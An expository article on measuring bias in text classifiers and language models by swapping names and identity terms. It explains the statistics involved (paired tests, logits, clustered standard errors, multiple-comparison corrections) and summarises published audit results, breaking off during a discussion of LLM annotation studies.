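# Measuring bias in text classifiers by swapping names and identity terms

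## What is a substitution effect, and what is it supposed to show?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a label or score to a text. Websites use classifiers to detect abusive comments, and employers use them to sort job applications. A general-purpose language model also counts as a classifier when someone prompts it to do this kind of task. A common way to check a classifier for bias is to replace one demographic word in a sentence and measure how much the score changes. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a model for detecting toxic comments that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2% likely, though neither sentence is rude to anyone.

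An identity term is a word that names or signals a demographic group, such as "gay" or "straight". A first name like "Lakisha" is also an identity term, because many Americans assume it belongs to a Black woman. Two texts that differ only in an identity term form a counterfactual pair. The substitution effect is the average signed change in the model's output across a set of these pairs, so increases and decreases can cancel out. People usually interpret it as the effect of the swapped term on the model.

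The 98% is the score, the probability that the model assigns to the label "toxic". Most classifiers first compute a logit, which can be any number, and then convert it to a score between 0 and 1. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 98% means odds of 49 to 1 and a logit of about 3.9, while a score of 2% has a logit of about −3.9. The opening pair therefore differs by 96 percentage points in score and by about 7.8 in logit.

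### Where the method comes from

The procedure comes from research on hiring. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) tested whether American employers treat Black and White applicants differently. Survey data could not settle this, because two workers who look alike to a researcher may look quite different to an employer who sees their applications. So between July 2001 and May 2002, their team sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. A typical advertisement got two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. Within each pair, the team randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records, then dropped a few, such as Maurice and Jerome, that were far more common among Black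 families but that many people in a Chicago street survey did not identify as Black.

Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with Black names 6.45%. The difference of 3.2 percentage points is about the increase expected from eight more years of work experience. Because names were assigned to résumés at random, the difference must come from the names. Concluding that it comes from race requires a further inference.

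The experiment could not show one employer the same résumé under both names and record both answers. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, set it out in the standard notation. Take one unit, here a résumé sent to an employer. Let Y(1) be the outcome if it carries a Black name and Y(0) the outcome if it carries a White name. The average treatment effect is the mean of the difference over all units:

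$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[\,Y(1) - Y(0)\,]$$

We can observe only one of the two outcomes for each unit, so we can't calculate any individual difference inside the brackets. Random assignment lets us estimate the average difference instead. We use the average for the résumés given Black names to estimate what the average would have been if all the résumés had Black names, and do the same for White names. The estimated effect is 6.45 − 9.65 = −3.2 percentage points.

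A classifier avoids this difficulty. A model with fixed weights scores each text independently, so a researcher can run it on both versions of a sentence without one score affecting the other. Feder and colleagues describe the predictor itself as the causal system here. For the opening pair, Y(1) is 0.98 and Y(0) is 0.02, so the difference is 0.96. The substitution effect is the mean of these differences. It is exact for the particular sentences in the test, unlike the estimate from a hiring experiment. A language model that samples its answers at random adds some noise, which a researcher can reduce by repeating the run or avoid by reading the probabilities directly.

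### How large the effect ought to be

An average treatment effect does not establish whether a classifier is fair. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed one influential standard, under which a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Applying this standard takes more than editing one field on a form, because any other facts about the person that group membership influences would change too.

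Their example is a car insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars. Members of a certain race also drive them more often, though they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. The insurer never looks at race. Yet some members of that race would have paid less if they had belonged to another group, because they would have driven a car of a different colour.

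Swapping a word is a much narrower operation. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) separately lists a narrower standard like this, called "causal fairness", which checks whether the output changes when the sensitive attribute is modified and every other feature is left alone. It is easier to apply than counterfactual fairness, but it misses cases like the red car. A person from another community might have written a different comment, with other topics and idioms, and a one-word swap leaves those unchanged. The narrowness does have an advantage. Social scientists dispute whether it makes sense to imagine changing someone's race and nothing else, and Garg and colleagues avoid that dispute because they change only words in a text, which is a well-defined operation.

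Swapping one word for another should sometimes change a classifier's score. "That's so gay" works as an insult on internet forums and "That's so straight" does not, so a good toxicity classifier should score them differently. They form an asymmetric pair, which is a counterfactual pair whose two texts deserve different labels. The label effect is the change in the correct label, as opposed to the model's prediction. A substitution effect looks suspicious to the extent that the label effect cannot account for it.

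### Spurious correlation

The usual explanation for a gap like the opening one is that human raters had relatively often marked training comments containing "gay" as toxic, and the model learned the association. A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and a label in the training data that a model uses even though the feature has less bearing on the correct label than the association implies. Feder and colleagues give the example of a research centre that trains a classifier to find a disease in doctors' notes from several hospitals. One hospital sees more of the disease and also opens every note with the same boilerplate. The boilerplate therefore predicts the disease in the training data, but it is useless for diagnosing patients within a single hospital.

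An association in the data does not prove that a model relies on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, having "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second was associated with roughly tenfold higher odds of a particular label. When the pattern was edited out and the predictions were compared, neither model met the paper's criteria for relying on it. The main argument for changing the input is that counting words in a training set can only suggest what a model might have learned.

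The intervention still needs someone to judge what the correct label would have been. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used a toy grammar to show that a word can correlate with the label even though changing the word would leave the correct label the same. A word can also be uncorrelated with the label even though changing it would change the label. Nearly every word correlates with the label to some extent, so identifying the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the subject. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that purely irrelevant features are less common in language tasks than features that have some bearing on the correct label, which a model may rely on too heavily.

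### Three ways an estimate can mislead

The swap may change something besides the group. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes every such edit as a compound treatment. Changing a patient's gender in a medical question means changing particular words, which have their own grammar, frequency and associations. Paired scores don't separate the effects of these features from the effect of gender, however many pairs there are.

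An employer might read "Lakisha" as a sign of a poor family as well as a Black one. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to check whether the names in their experiment differed in mothers' education. On average, 61% of girls with the experiment's Black names had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 70% of all Black girls. For the White girls' names the figure was 92%, compared with 84% of all White girls. The chosen names therefore exaggerated the class difference, at least for women. But if class were driving the callbacks, names associated with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks than other names of the same race and sex. In all four groups, the correlation was negative. This is only weak evidence against the class explanation, because no group had more than nine names and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

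An average can also mislead because the effect varies from sentence to sentence, so it depends on which sentences the researcher chose. An effect modifier is a property of the sentence that makes the substitution effect larger or smaller. Résumé quality may have played the same role in the hiring experiment, where the gap between White and Black names was 2.3 points for weaker résumés and 4.1 for stronger ones, but the difference between those gaps could easily be chance.

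Suppose that swapping the identity term moves a classifier's score by 96 points in a bland sentence but by only one point in a sentence with an obscenity, where the score is near 100% whatever the term. The same model would then have an average effect of 48.5 points on a test set with equal numbers of each kind of sentence, and 10.5 points on one with nine obscene sentences for every bland one.

How much the effect varies across sentences also depends on the scale. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* makes this general point about effect modification in medical research. If a swap multiplies the odds of "toxic" by 1.5 in every sentence, the effect in logits is about 0.41 everywhere, so there is no modification. In scores, the same swap takes one sentence from 50% to 60% and another from 98% to 98.7%.

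A different error arises when the two terms appear in different sentences. Someone might collect real comments, average the scores of those that mention gay people, and subtract the average for those that mention straight people. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) explains the problem with such comparisons, using a classifier that judges the sentiment of political commentary. Columnists choose their adjectives partly according to the politician they are writing about, so a comparison of articles with and without positive adjectives is partly a comparison of politicians. The politician is a confounder, something that differs between the compared groups of texts and also affects the score.

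The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* treats effect modification as "entirely different from confounding", though the two are easy to mix up. In its example, an exposure triples the rate of some outcome in men and raises it by half in women. Sex may then be an effect modifier, and both figures can be correct. Averaging them hides the difference between men and women but doesn't attribute any of the effect to the wrong cause. When there is a confounder, part of the measured difference is due to it, so attributing the whole difference to the exposure is a mistake.

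The same property of a text can be a modifier or a confounder. Sentence length cannot confound a set of true counterfactual pairs, because each pair uses the same sentence for both terms, but the effect may well be larger in short sentences than in long ones. If a test instead puts one term mostly in short sentences and the other mostly in long ones, length also becomes a confounder. A researcher can deal with a modifier by reporting the effect separately for short and long sentences. The simplest way to remove the confounder is to use the same sentences for both terms.

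## How is the average effect calculated, and how certain is it?

A researcher first chooses identity terms. Garg and colleagues used 50, including "gay", "straight", "Jewish" and "Muslim". Tests with first names need several names for each group, because any single name has its own associations.

One way to put the terms in sentences is to write templates, which are sentence frames with a slot for the identity term. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) builds a test set called the Equity Evaluation Corpus by filling eleven templates, such as "I talked to [person] yesterday", with names and phrases like "my daughter". Templates produce pairs of sentences that differ only in the identity term, but they are shorter and plainer than most of what people write online.

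The other option is to edit real text. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources and replaced a pronoun in each comment with a name. They searched for pronouns because comments that already mention particular names tend to reflect the culture those names come from. A swap in a long comment may produce nonsense, so Garg and colleagues measured the effect only in texts of up to ten tokens (roughly, words). They also separated toxic from non-toxic comments because they expected more asymmetric pairs among the toxic ones.

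Next, the researcher runs the classifier on every version of every sentence. A prompted language model needs an extra step to turn its answer into a score. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model, yes-or-no questions about fictional people, such as whether a firm should offer an applicant a job. They took the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word, and divided the probability of "yes" by the sum of the two.

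The rest is subtraction and averaging. Let f be the score, and let $x_i^a$ and $x_i^b$ be sentence i with term a and with term b. The change for that pair is

$$d_i = f(x_i^b) - f(x_i^a)$$

and over n pairs

$$\text{substitution effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \qquad\qquad \text{absolute gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i|$$

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the predicted label changes. If the classifier labels a text toxic whenever its score reaches a threshold c, the label changes when one text in the pair scores below c and the other scores at or above it.

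Garg and colleagues call their version of the absolute gap the counterfactual token fairness gap. They take a text x, make the set Φ(x) of all versions with a different identity term, and average the size of the change over that set:

$$\text{gap}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \in \Phi(x)}\,|f(x) - f(x')|$$

They then average the effect over all texts that contain an identity term. This average combines all the terms on the list, so it doesn't show which term is responsible.

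### A worked example

The scores below are invented. They come from an imaginary toxicity classifier, three templates and two pairs of names.

| Template | Names | Score with first name | Score with second name | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [Name] asked the moderators to step in. | Emily, Lakisha | 0.25 | 0.55 | +0.30 |
| [Name] asked the moderators to step in. | Greg, Jamal | 0.25 | 0.45 | +0.20 |
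| I argued with [name] all evening. | Emily, Lakisha | 0.70 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| I argued with [name] all evening. | Greg, Jamal | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| [Name] is running for the school board. | Emily, Lakisha | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| [Name] is running for the school board. | Greg, Jamal | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The Black names raise the score in the first template and lower it in the second. The changes add up to zero, so the substitution effect is zero. Their sizes add up to 1.20, so the absolute gap is 0.20. Reporting only the substitution effect would wrongly suggest that the names make no difference, when they change every score by at least ten percentage points.

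The absolute gap is never smaller than the size of the substitution effect, and the two are equal only when no two changes go in opposite directions. Reporting both is useful because the difference between them shows how much the changes cancelled out. However, the absolute gap is positive for any classifier that reacts to words at all. If the changes were only noise, normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, the absolute gap would be about 0.8s. Interpreting the absolute gap therefore requires comparing it with the gap from harmless edits, such as paraphrases.

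Three of the six pairs flip at a threshold of 0.5, one at 0.65, and none at 0.8. The flip rate is the closest of these measures to what users experience if a website deletes every comment above the threshold. But it leaves out every change that doesn't cross the threshold, and it counts a tiny change that does cross as much as a huge one. It also doesn't show the direction of the changes unless the researcher counts upward and downward flips separately.

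### Measures for a whole list of names

Prabhakaran and colleagues compared many names at once, using four measures they defined. Here x is an original comment containing a pronoun, and $x_n$ is the same comment with the pronoun replaced by name n. X is the set of comments and N is the set of names. The label y is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise.

$$\text{ScoreSens}(n) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\,[\,f(x_n) - f(x)\,]$$

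$$\text{ScoreDev} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\,[\,\text{StdDev}_{n \in N}\, f(x_n)\,]$$

$$\text{ScoreRange} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\,[\,\max_{n \in N} f(x_n) - \min_{n \in N} f(x_n)\,]$$

$$\text{LabelDist} = \mathbb{E}_{n \in N}\,[\,\text{Jaccard}(\{x: y(x)=1\},\ \{x: y(x_n)=1\})\,]$$

ScoreSens is a substitution effect with the pronoun version as the baseline. Subtracting one name's ScoreSens from another's gives the substitution effect between the two names, because the baseline score, f(x), drops out. Like any signed average, ScoreSens can hide increases and decreases that cancel out.

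The value of ScoreSens also depends on the baseline. In *Automated Ableism*, Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) used it to test words for disabilities, comparing each sentence with one that had no group word. Their figure therefore includes any effect of simply adding a descriptive word. To account for this, they also tested ordinary adjectives such as "new" and "big".

ScoreDev and ScoreRange measure how much the scores for one sentence vary across the names, so opposite effects in different sentences can't cancel. In the invented example, ScoreDev is 0.10 and ScoreRange is 0.25. Neither number shows which names score higher. Adding names to the list can increase ScoreRange but never lower it, so ScoreRange is hard to compare between tests with lists of different lengths.

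LabelDist uses the Jaccard distance, which for two sets A and B is 1 − |A∩B|/|A∪B|. Suppose a classifier labels 40 of 1,000 comments toxic with the pronoun and 40 with a certain name, and 30 comments are in both groups. Then 50 comments are labeled toxic in at least one version, and 20 of those change label, so the distance is 0.4. The flip rate is 2%, because its denominator also includes the 950 comments that are not labeled toxic in either version. When a classifier labels few texts toxic, a few changed labels can produce a very high LabelDist. This may be why Venkit and colleagues found a LabelDist of 0.93 for clinical disability terms in one toxicity classifier, even though its ScoreSens for the same terms was 0.01.

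### Probability or logit

All of these measures can use logits instead of scores, and the choice can change the conclusion. A shift of 0.5 logits moves a score of 0.50 to 0.62, but it moves a score of 0.95 only to 0.97. Averages of scores therefore depend mostly on sentences in the middle of the scale, while averages of logits give much more weight to sentences near the ends.

The average change in score and the average change in logits can have opposite signs. Suppose a swap raises one sentence's score from 0.50 to 0.60 and lowers another's from 0.98 to 0.90. The average change in score is +0.01, and the average change in logits is −0.64.

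Logits suit statistical modelling because they have no floor or ceiling. In the comments that Prabhakaran and colleagues tested, names made less difference to the scores of sentences that were already highly toxic (the correlation between the size of the change and the original score was −0.48). This may partly be because scores cannot exceed 1. Tamkin and colleagues fitted their model to logits for their main results and explained that an effect of +1.0 would raise a score of 0.50 to 0.73.

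However, logits exaggerate differences nobody would notice. For example, going from 0.999 to 0.9999 is a change of 2.3 logits. Rounding is also a problem because a score rounded to 1.00 has an infinite logit. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) tested six models built for automated decisions. One of them outputs probabilities in steps of 0.01, so Havinga treated every score above 0.995 as 0.995 and every score below 0.005 as 0.005.

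Havinga also reported the results of swapping "male" for "female" in three units. In five of the models, the swap raised the logit of a favourable answer by between 0.05 and 0.10. No model's probability moved by more than 1.5 percentage points on average. The swap changed the top answer in 34 to 110 of 3,150 pairs (1% to 3.5%), depending on the model. The number of changed answers is the most relevant measure if an application acts on the top answer, and the change in probability is the most relevant if people see the probability itself. The logit is best for comparing the strength of an effect across sentences with very different starting scores.

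### Standard errors and the paired t-test

The main uncertainty in a substitution effect concerns the sentences that nobody tested. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating test questions as a random draw from an imaginary, infinitely large population of questions. The standard error then describes how much the average would typically vary from one draw to another:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

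Here $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the changes $d_i$. In the worked example it is 0.23, so the standard error is about 0.096. With only six pairs, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.57 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −0.25 to +0.25, so an estimate of zero from this test would be compatible with a large effect in either direction.

The paired t-test divides the average change by its standard error. A researcher uses the result, t, to calculate a p-value, the probability of getting an average at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero. Analyzing the change within each pair is much more precise than comparing two separate averages, because a sentence usually gets similar scores with either name, whether it is hostile or bland. If the two sets of scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.9, pairing reduces the variance of the estimate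 by 90% and the standard error by about two thirds.

If a language model samples its answers and the researcher cannot see their probabilities, Miller recommends averaging several answers to each question before calculating the standard error. Counting each answer as a separate question would overstate the precision. Miller advises against removing the randomness by setting the model's sampling temperature to zero. The model would then always give its most probable answer, so a "yes" probability of 0.51 would become 1 and 0.49 would become 0. In one of Miller's examples, this rounding triples the variance between questions.

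### Correcting for many tests

A p-value below 0.05 is weak evidence if it is the lowest of many. Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested 219 submissions to a sentiment analysis competition for both gender and race bias, which made 438 tests. Even if no submission were biased, about 22 tests would fall below 0.05 by chance, on average. Kiritchenko and Mohammad therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so they required a p-value below 0.05/438, or about 0.0001.

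Holm's method gives the same protection against even one false positive but misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

An effect that looks convincing on its own can lose significance even under the lenient method. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five language models judge job applications, credit files and emergency patients under different names. On a five-point scale, the models rated job applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher than those with White names, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. The interval excludes zero, but this was one of 36 planned comparisons, and none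 was significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

### Why shared templates and names widen the interval

The formula for the standard error assumes that the pairs are independent. In most tests they are not, because researchers reuse a few templates and a few names in every combination. A template that produces unusual classifier output affects every pair built from it, as does a name that many people associate with a celebrity.

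The worked example has six pairs but only three templates, and in each of the first two templates, both name pairs moved the score in the same direction. Averaging within each template leaves three numbers: +0.25, −0.25 and 0. The standard error of their mean is 0.144, compared with 0.096 for the six separate pairs. With only three observations, the 95% interval must also be wider, at 4.3 standard errors each way, so it now runs from −0.62 to +0.62.

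A clustered standard error does a similar job without averaging first. Miller gives one for comparing two models on the same questions, and the algebra is the same for one model and two versions of a sentence. It adds up the deviations within each cluster c, here a template, before squaring them:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

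The standard error grows if the pairs from one template all deviate from the average in the same direction, because their deviations add up. If the pairs are unrelated, their deviations tend to cancel, and the standard error is close to the one the ordinary formula gives.

Clustering by template alone doesn't deal with shared names. *Asymptotic Theory for Two-Way Clustering* explains the general problem with pupils and teachers: the 2023 paper points out that results from two different students may still be related because the students have the same teacher. Two pairs with different templates may likewise share a name. One way to allow for both is to treat sentences and names as random draws. For sentence i and name pair j, the change becomes

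$$d_{ij} = \delta + s_i + m_j + e_{ij}$$

where δ is the average effect in the wider population, $s_i$ is the peculiarity of the sentence, $m_j$ that of the name pair, and $e_{ij}$ whatever remains. If a test combines S sentences with N name pairs in every possible way, the variance of its average is

$$\text{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_m^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{SN}$$

Suppose that each of the three standard deviations is 0.05, and a researcher uses 100 sentences and five name pairs. Treating the 500 changes as independent gives a standard error of about 0.004. The correct figure is 0.023, nearly six times as large. Almost all of it comes from having only five name pairs, so even a million sentences would leave the standard error above 0.022.

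Researchers estimate this extra uncertainty in several ways. Tamkin and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates an average effect while allowing each of their 70 decision questions its own baseline and its own response to gender, race and age. They got very similar results by averaging within each question and calculating the standard error from those averages. Havinga reused the 70 questions and applied the bootstrap, which draws 70 questions at random from the original 70, with repeats allowed, recalculates the average, and does this thousands of times to see how much the average varies. Importantly, each draw takes a whole question, with all 45 of its combinations of age and race.

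Whether answers are clustered by name can decide whether a finding counts as significant. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models how much to invest in a startup, using 36 founder names. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 invested more in founders with French names than in those with White American names, by 0.30 standard deviations. A year later the difference was zero. The p-value for this change was below 0.001 after Holm's correction for nine comparisons when each of the 5,400 answers per year was counted as a separate observation. But only six of the names were French, and when Facchini clustered the answers by name, the p-value was 0.015 before correction and 0.131 after it. The change in the model's overall pattern was still significant in a joint test of all nine comparisons, also clustered by name (p = 0.005).

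Clustering does not always make this much difference. Miller found that it roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an audit of cultural values in language models, 27% of the variation in responses came from differences between prompts, yet the main result remained highly significant after a correction for this. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) combined 116 survey questions with up to 2,700 biographical profiles and clustered by both. The large effects of a profile's ideology remained significant, but several small effects of race and age did not. Small effects are the most likely to lose significance, and the effects of names are often small.

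### When a result extends to new names

Psychologists and linguists have known about this problem since the 1970s as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, the mistake of treating a sample of words as if it were the whole language. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment about two experimenters with opposite theories of how people respond to nouns and verbs. Each tests a different sample of words on people and finds statistically significant support for a different theory. Both results may be correct for the words tested. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) describes how researchers in those fields turned to mixed-effects models to avoid the fallacy.

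Whether names should count as a sample depends on the claim. Someone comparing how a classifier treats "gay" and "straight" is interested in those words themselves, so only the sentences are a sample. Someone who tests "Lakisha" and "Jamal" usually wants to make a claim about Black names in general, which requires several names per group and a standard error that includes the variation between them. Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged over 20 Black and 20 White names before running their t-test for race, which reduces the influence of any one name. But they then treated those averages as fixed, so their p-values apply only to the 40 names they used. They also counted 144 sentence frames as independent, although these came from only eleven templates.

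A simple check is to drop each name in turn and recalculate. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with 40 names, and none of their main estimates moved by more than 0.02 standard deviations. This suggests that no single name had much influence on their results, but they had only five names for each combination of race and gender.

No formula can correct for an unrepresentative list. Prabhakaran and colleagues deliberately chose controversial public figures, because a classifier was more likely to have picked up associations with them, so their results are weak evidence about ordinary names. Facchini had ChatGPT generate the 36 founder names and did not check how people perceive them. Clustering by name accounts for the small number of names, but the results generalise only to the kind of name that ChatGPT produces on request.

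### When the interval includes zero

A result that is not significant may mean that the effect is tiny or that the test was too small to find it. The standard error helps distinguish the two. A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. Vohra and Ravikiran's standard error for the ratings of job applicants was 0.023 points, so their test had at least an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 0.064 points or more.

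Vohra and Ravikiran also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out an effect of a certain size. An earlier study of charitable aid had found gaps of 0.090 points when models rated applicants and 0.067 positions when models ranked them. The data for job applicants only just ruled out a rating gap as large as 0.090, since they were consistent with gaps of up to 0.084. For loan applicants, the smallest ranking gap the test could reliably detect was 0.132 positions, about twice the published gap, so it could easily have missed a gap of 0.067.

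## What have these tests found?

### Two hundred sentiment systems

Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran the first swap test on many systems at once, as part of a 2018 competition in which 50 teams built programs to rate tweets. Depending on the task, a program rated how much anger, fear, joy or sadness the writer felt, or how positive the writer's mood was, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every team also had to run its program on the swap-test sentences. The organisers revealed the purpose of these sentences only after the competition, so teams had little reason to tune their programs for them.

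The second set was the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which contains 8,640 sentences built from eleven templates. Seven templates include an emotion word, as in "[person] feels miserable", and four are neutral, such as "I saw [person] in the market." With 20 emotion words for each emotional template, there are 144 sentence frames. Sixty names and phrases fill the person slot in each frame. Each frame gives eleven gender comparisons, ten between paired phrases such as "my daughter" and "my son" and one between the average scores for female and male names, for a total of 1,584 per system. Each frame also gives one race comparison, between the average scores for Black and White names, for a total of 144.

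Of the 219 submissions, 167 (76%) gave significantly different scores by gender and 186 (85%) by race, after the correction for 438 tests. The table shows how many submissions' scores differed significantly in each direction.

| Rating | Submissions | Higher for women | Higher for men | Higher for Black names | Higher for White names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 29 | 12 |
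| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 35 | 5 |
| Positive mood | 36 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 29 |

The pattern is clearer for race than for gender. Most systems gave Black names higher scores for the three unpleasant emotions and White names higher scores for joy and positive mood, in line with a common American stereotype. Which gender scored higher depended on the emotion, and the systems split almost evenly on sadness.

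The differences were small, averaging at most 0.03 among submissions with a significant result. Kiritchenko and Mohammad calculated this figure by averaging the pairs that moved up separately from the pairs that moved down. For example, in submissions that rated women as angrier, scores rose by an average of 0.019 in pairs where the woman scored higher and fell by an average of 0.014 in the rest. The substitution effect combines both kinds of pair, so it must be smaller than 0.019 for these submissions. The largest change in any single pair was 0.34, from a gender swap.

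The averages for race were smaller still, at 0.012 or less. But averaging over 20 names per group evens out the scores, so the figures don't show that these systems reacted less to race than to gender.

Submissions with no significant gender difference rarely ignored gender. On anger, the 12 such submissions had average changes of 0.042 upward and 0.043 downward, more than twice as large as those of the other submissions, but the changes had no consistent direction. Most submissions with no significant difference also did badly at rating real tweets.

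Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeated the gender analysis on the four neutral templates alone. Only 29 submissions now had a significant difference, which is unsurprising with 44 comparisons instead of 1,584. The differences in those submissions tended to be larger than before. For positive mood, the ones that favoured women had an average increase of 0.039, compared with 0.023 on the full corpus. Kiritchenko and Mohammad concluded that gender words can matter more when a sentence contains no emotion word. This is plausible, but a test with few comparisons detects only large differences, so the submissions that reach significance would show larger differences anyway. Across all submissions, the average increase went from 0.020 to 0.025 for positive mood and stayed at 0.022 for fear.

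The competition also included a simple baseline that used only which words a text contained. It gave men higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, and women higher scores for positive mood. The baseline was trained only on the training tweets and their labels, so it must have learned these differences from them.

For race, the baseline gave White names higher scores on all four emotions and Black names higher scores on positive mood. Most submissions did the opposite, except on joy. The usual racial pattern therefore probably came from the other resources that teams added, such as sentiment dictionaries and word representations learned from large collections of text, although Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not test this. They call the baseline's racial bias small, noting that its score changes varied by less than 0.002 between sentences. This is weak evidence of a small bias, because a model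 that adds up a fixed weight for each word produces nearly the same change in every sentence, however large the change is.

Researchers still use the corpus. In *No LLM is Free From Bias*, Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025) had four small language models rate the emotion in its sentences from 1 to 100. The ratings were slightly higher for women, and the direction of the racial difference varied between models.

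### Names in real comments

Prabhakaran and colleagues swapped the names of controversial public figures into comments from Facebook, Reddit and a fitness forum. Two neural networks scored the resulting comments, one for toxicity from 0 to 1 and the other for sentiment from −1 to +1.

When only the name in a comment changed, the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 0.10 to 0.12 for toxicity and 0.36 to 0.42 for sentiment, depending on where the comments came from. Prabhakaran and colleagues concluded that the sentiment model was much more sensitive to names. But the sentiment scale is twice as wide as the toxicity scale, so the gaps were 10% to 12% of the scale for toxicity and 18% to 21% for sentiment.

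These gaps compare the two most extreme names for each comment. A typical name changed the score much less, with a standard deviation across names of about 0.02 for toxicity and 0.07 to 0.08 for sentiment. In the Reddit comments, replacing the pronoun with certain names raised the toxicity score by a little over 0.03 on average, while other names lowered it by almost 0.02. Names of politicians and actors tended to raise it more than names of musicians and athletes.

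Even small changes in score altered many labels. Of the comments labeled toxic with either the pronoun or the name, 10% to 40% were labeled non-toxic in the other version, depending on the threshold.

The same name can get a more favourable score from one model and a less favourable score from another. In tests by Prabhakaran and colleagues, a toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69, but a sentiment model rated the Rihanna sentence as more negative (−0.60 against −0.30). These results show that models pick up associations with famous individuals. The study did not report an average difference between racial groups.

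### Sentiment in four more languages

In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023) adapted the Equity Evaluation Corpus to Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. Native speakers helped rewrite the templates because word-for-word translation would have produced odd or ungrammatical sentences. All four versions test for gender bias. The Japanese and German versions also compare people from ethnic minorities with people whose background the sentence doesn't state, for example by replacing "him" with "the Turkish man". The Spanish version uses names associated with migrants.

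The team trained two main kinds of classifier on Amazon reviews to predict a rating from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). One was a word-counting model similar to the 2018 baseline. The other started from BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of general text.

The word-counting models had the largest average differences in every language, for both gender and race. English models tended to show less bias than models for the other four languages. The gender differences often disfavored men. In the 2018 competition, 22 of the 31 submissions with a significant gender difference in positive mood also scored women higher. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that a sentiment model may associate men with violence and aggression.

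When a sentence mentioned a minority, the German word-counting model often switched from "very positive" to "very negative", and the Japanese one from "neutral" to "very negative". The BERT models made many smaller changes in both directions, which partly cancelled out.

In the 2018 results, outside language resources seemed a likely source of racial bias, but here models with general training showed less of it. Part of the reason may be that the word-counting models were poor classifiers. They scored between 0.38 and 0.53 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, while the BERT models scored between 0.56 and 0.65. Weak systems also tended to be erratic in the 2018 competition.

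### Language models that label text

Many researchers and companies now ask a general-purpose language model to label their texts instead of training a classifier. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 such models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. One experiment used names and the other used dialect.

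In the first experiment, Törnberg put 200 names into 211 short self-introductions. A typical one reads "Hi, I'm [name]. I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the speakers, such as whether they were intelligent, lazy or hireable. Törnberg compared the share of "yes" answers for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic names with the share for White names of the same gender.

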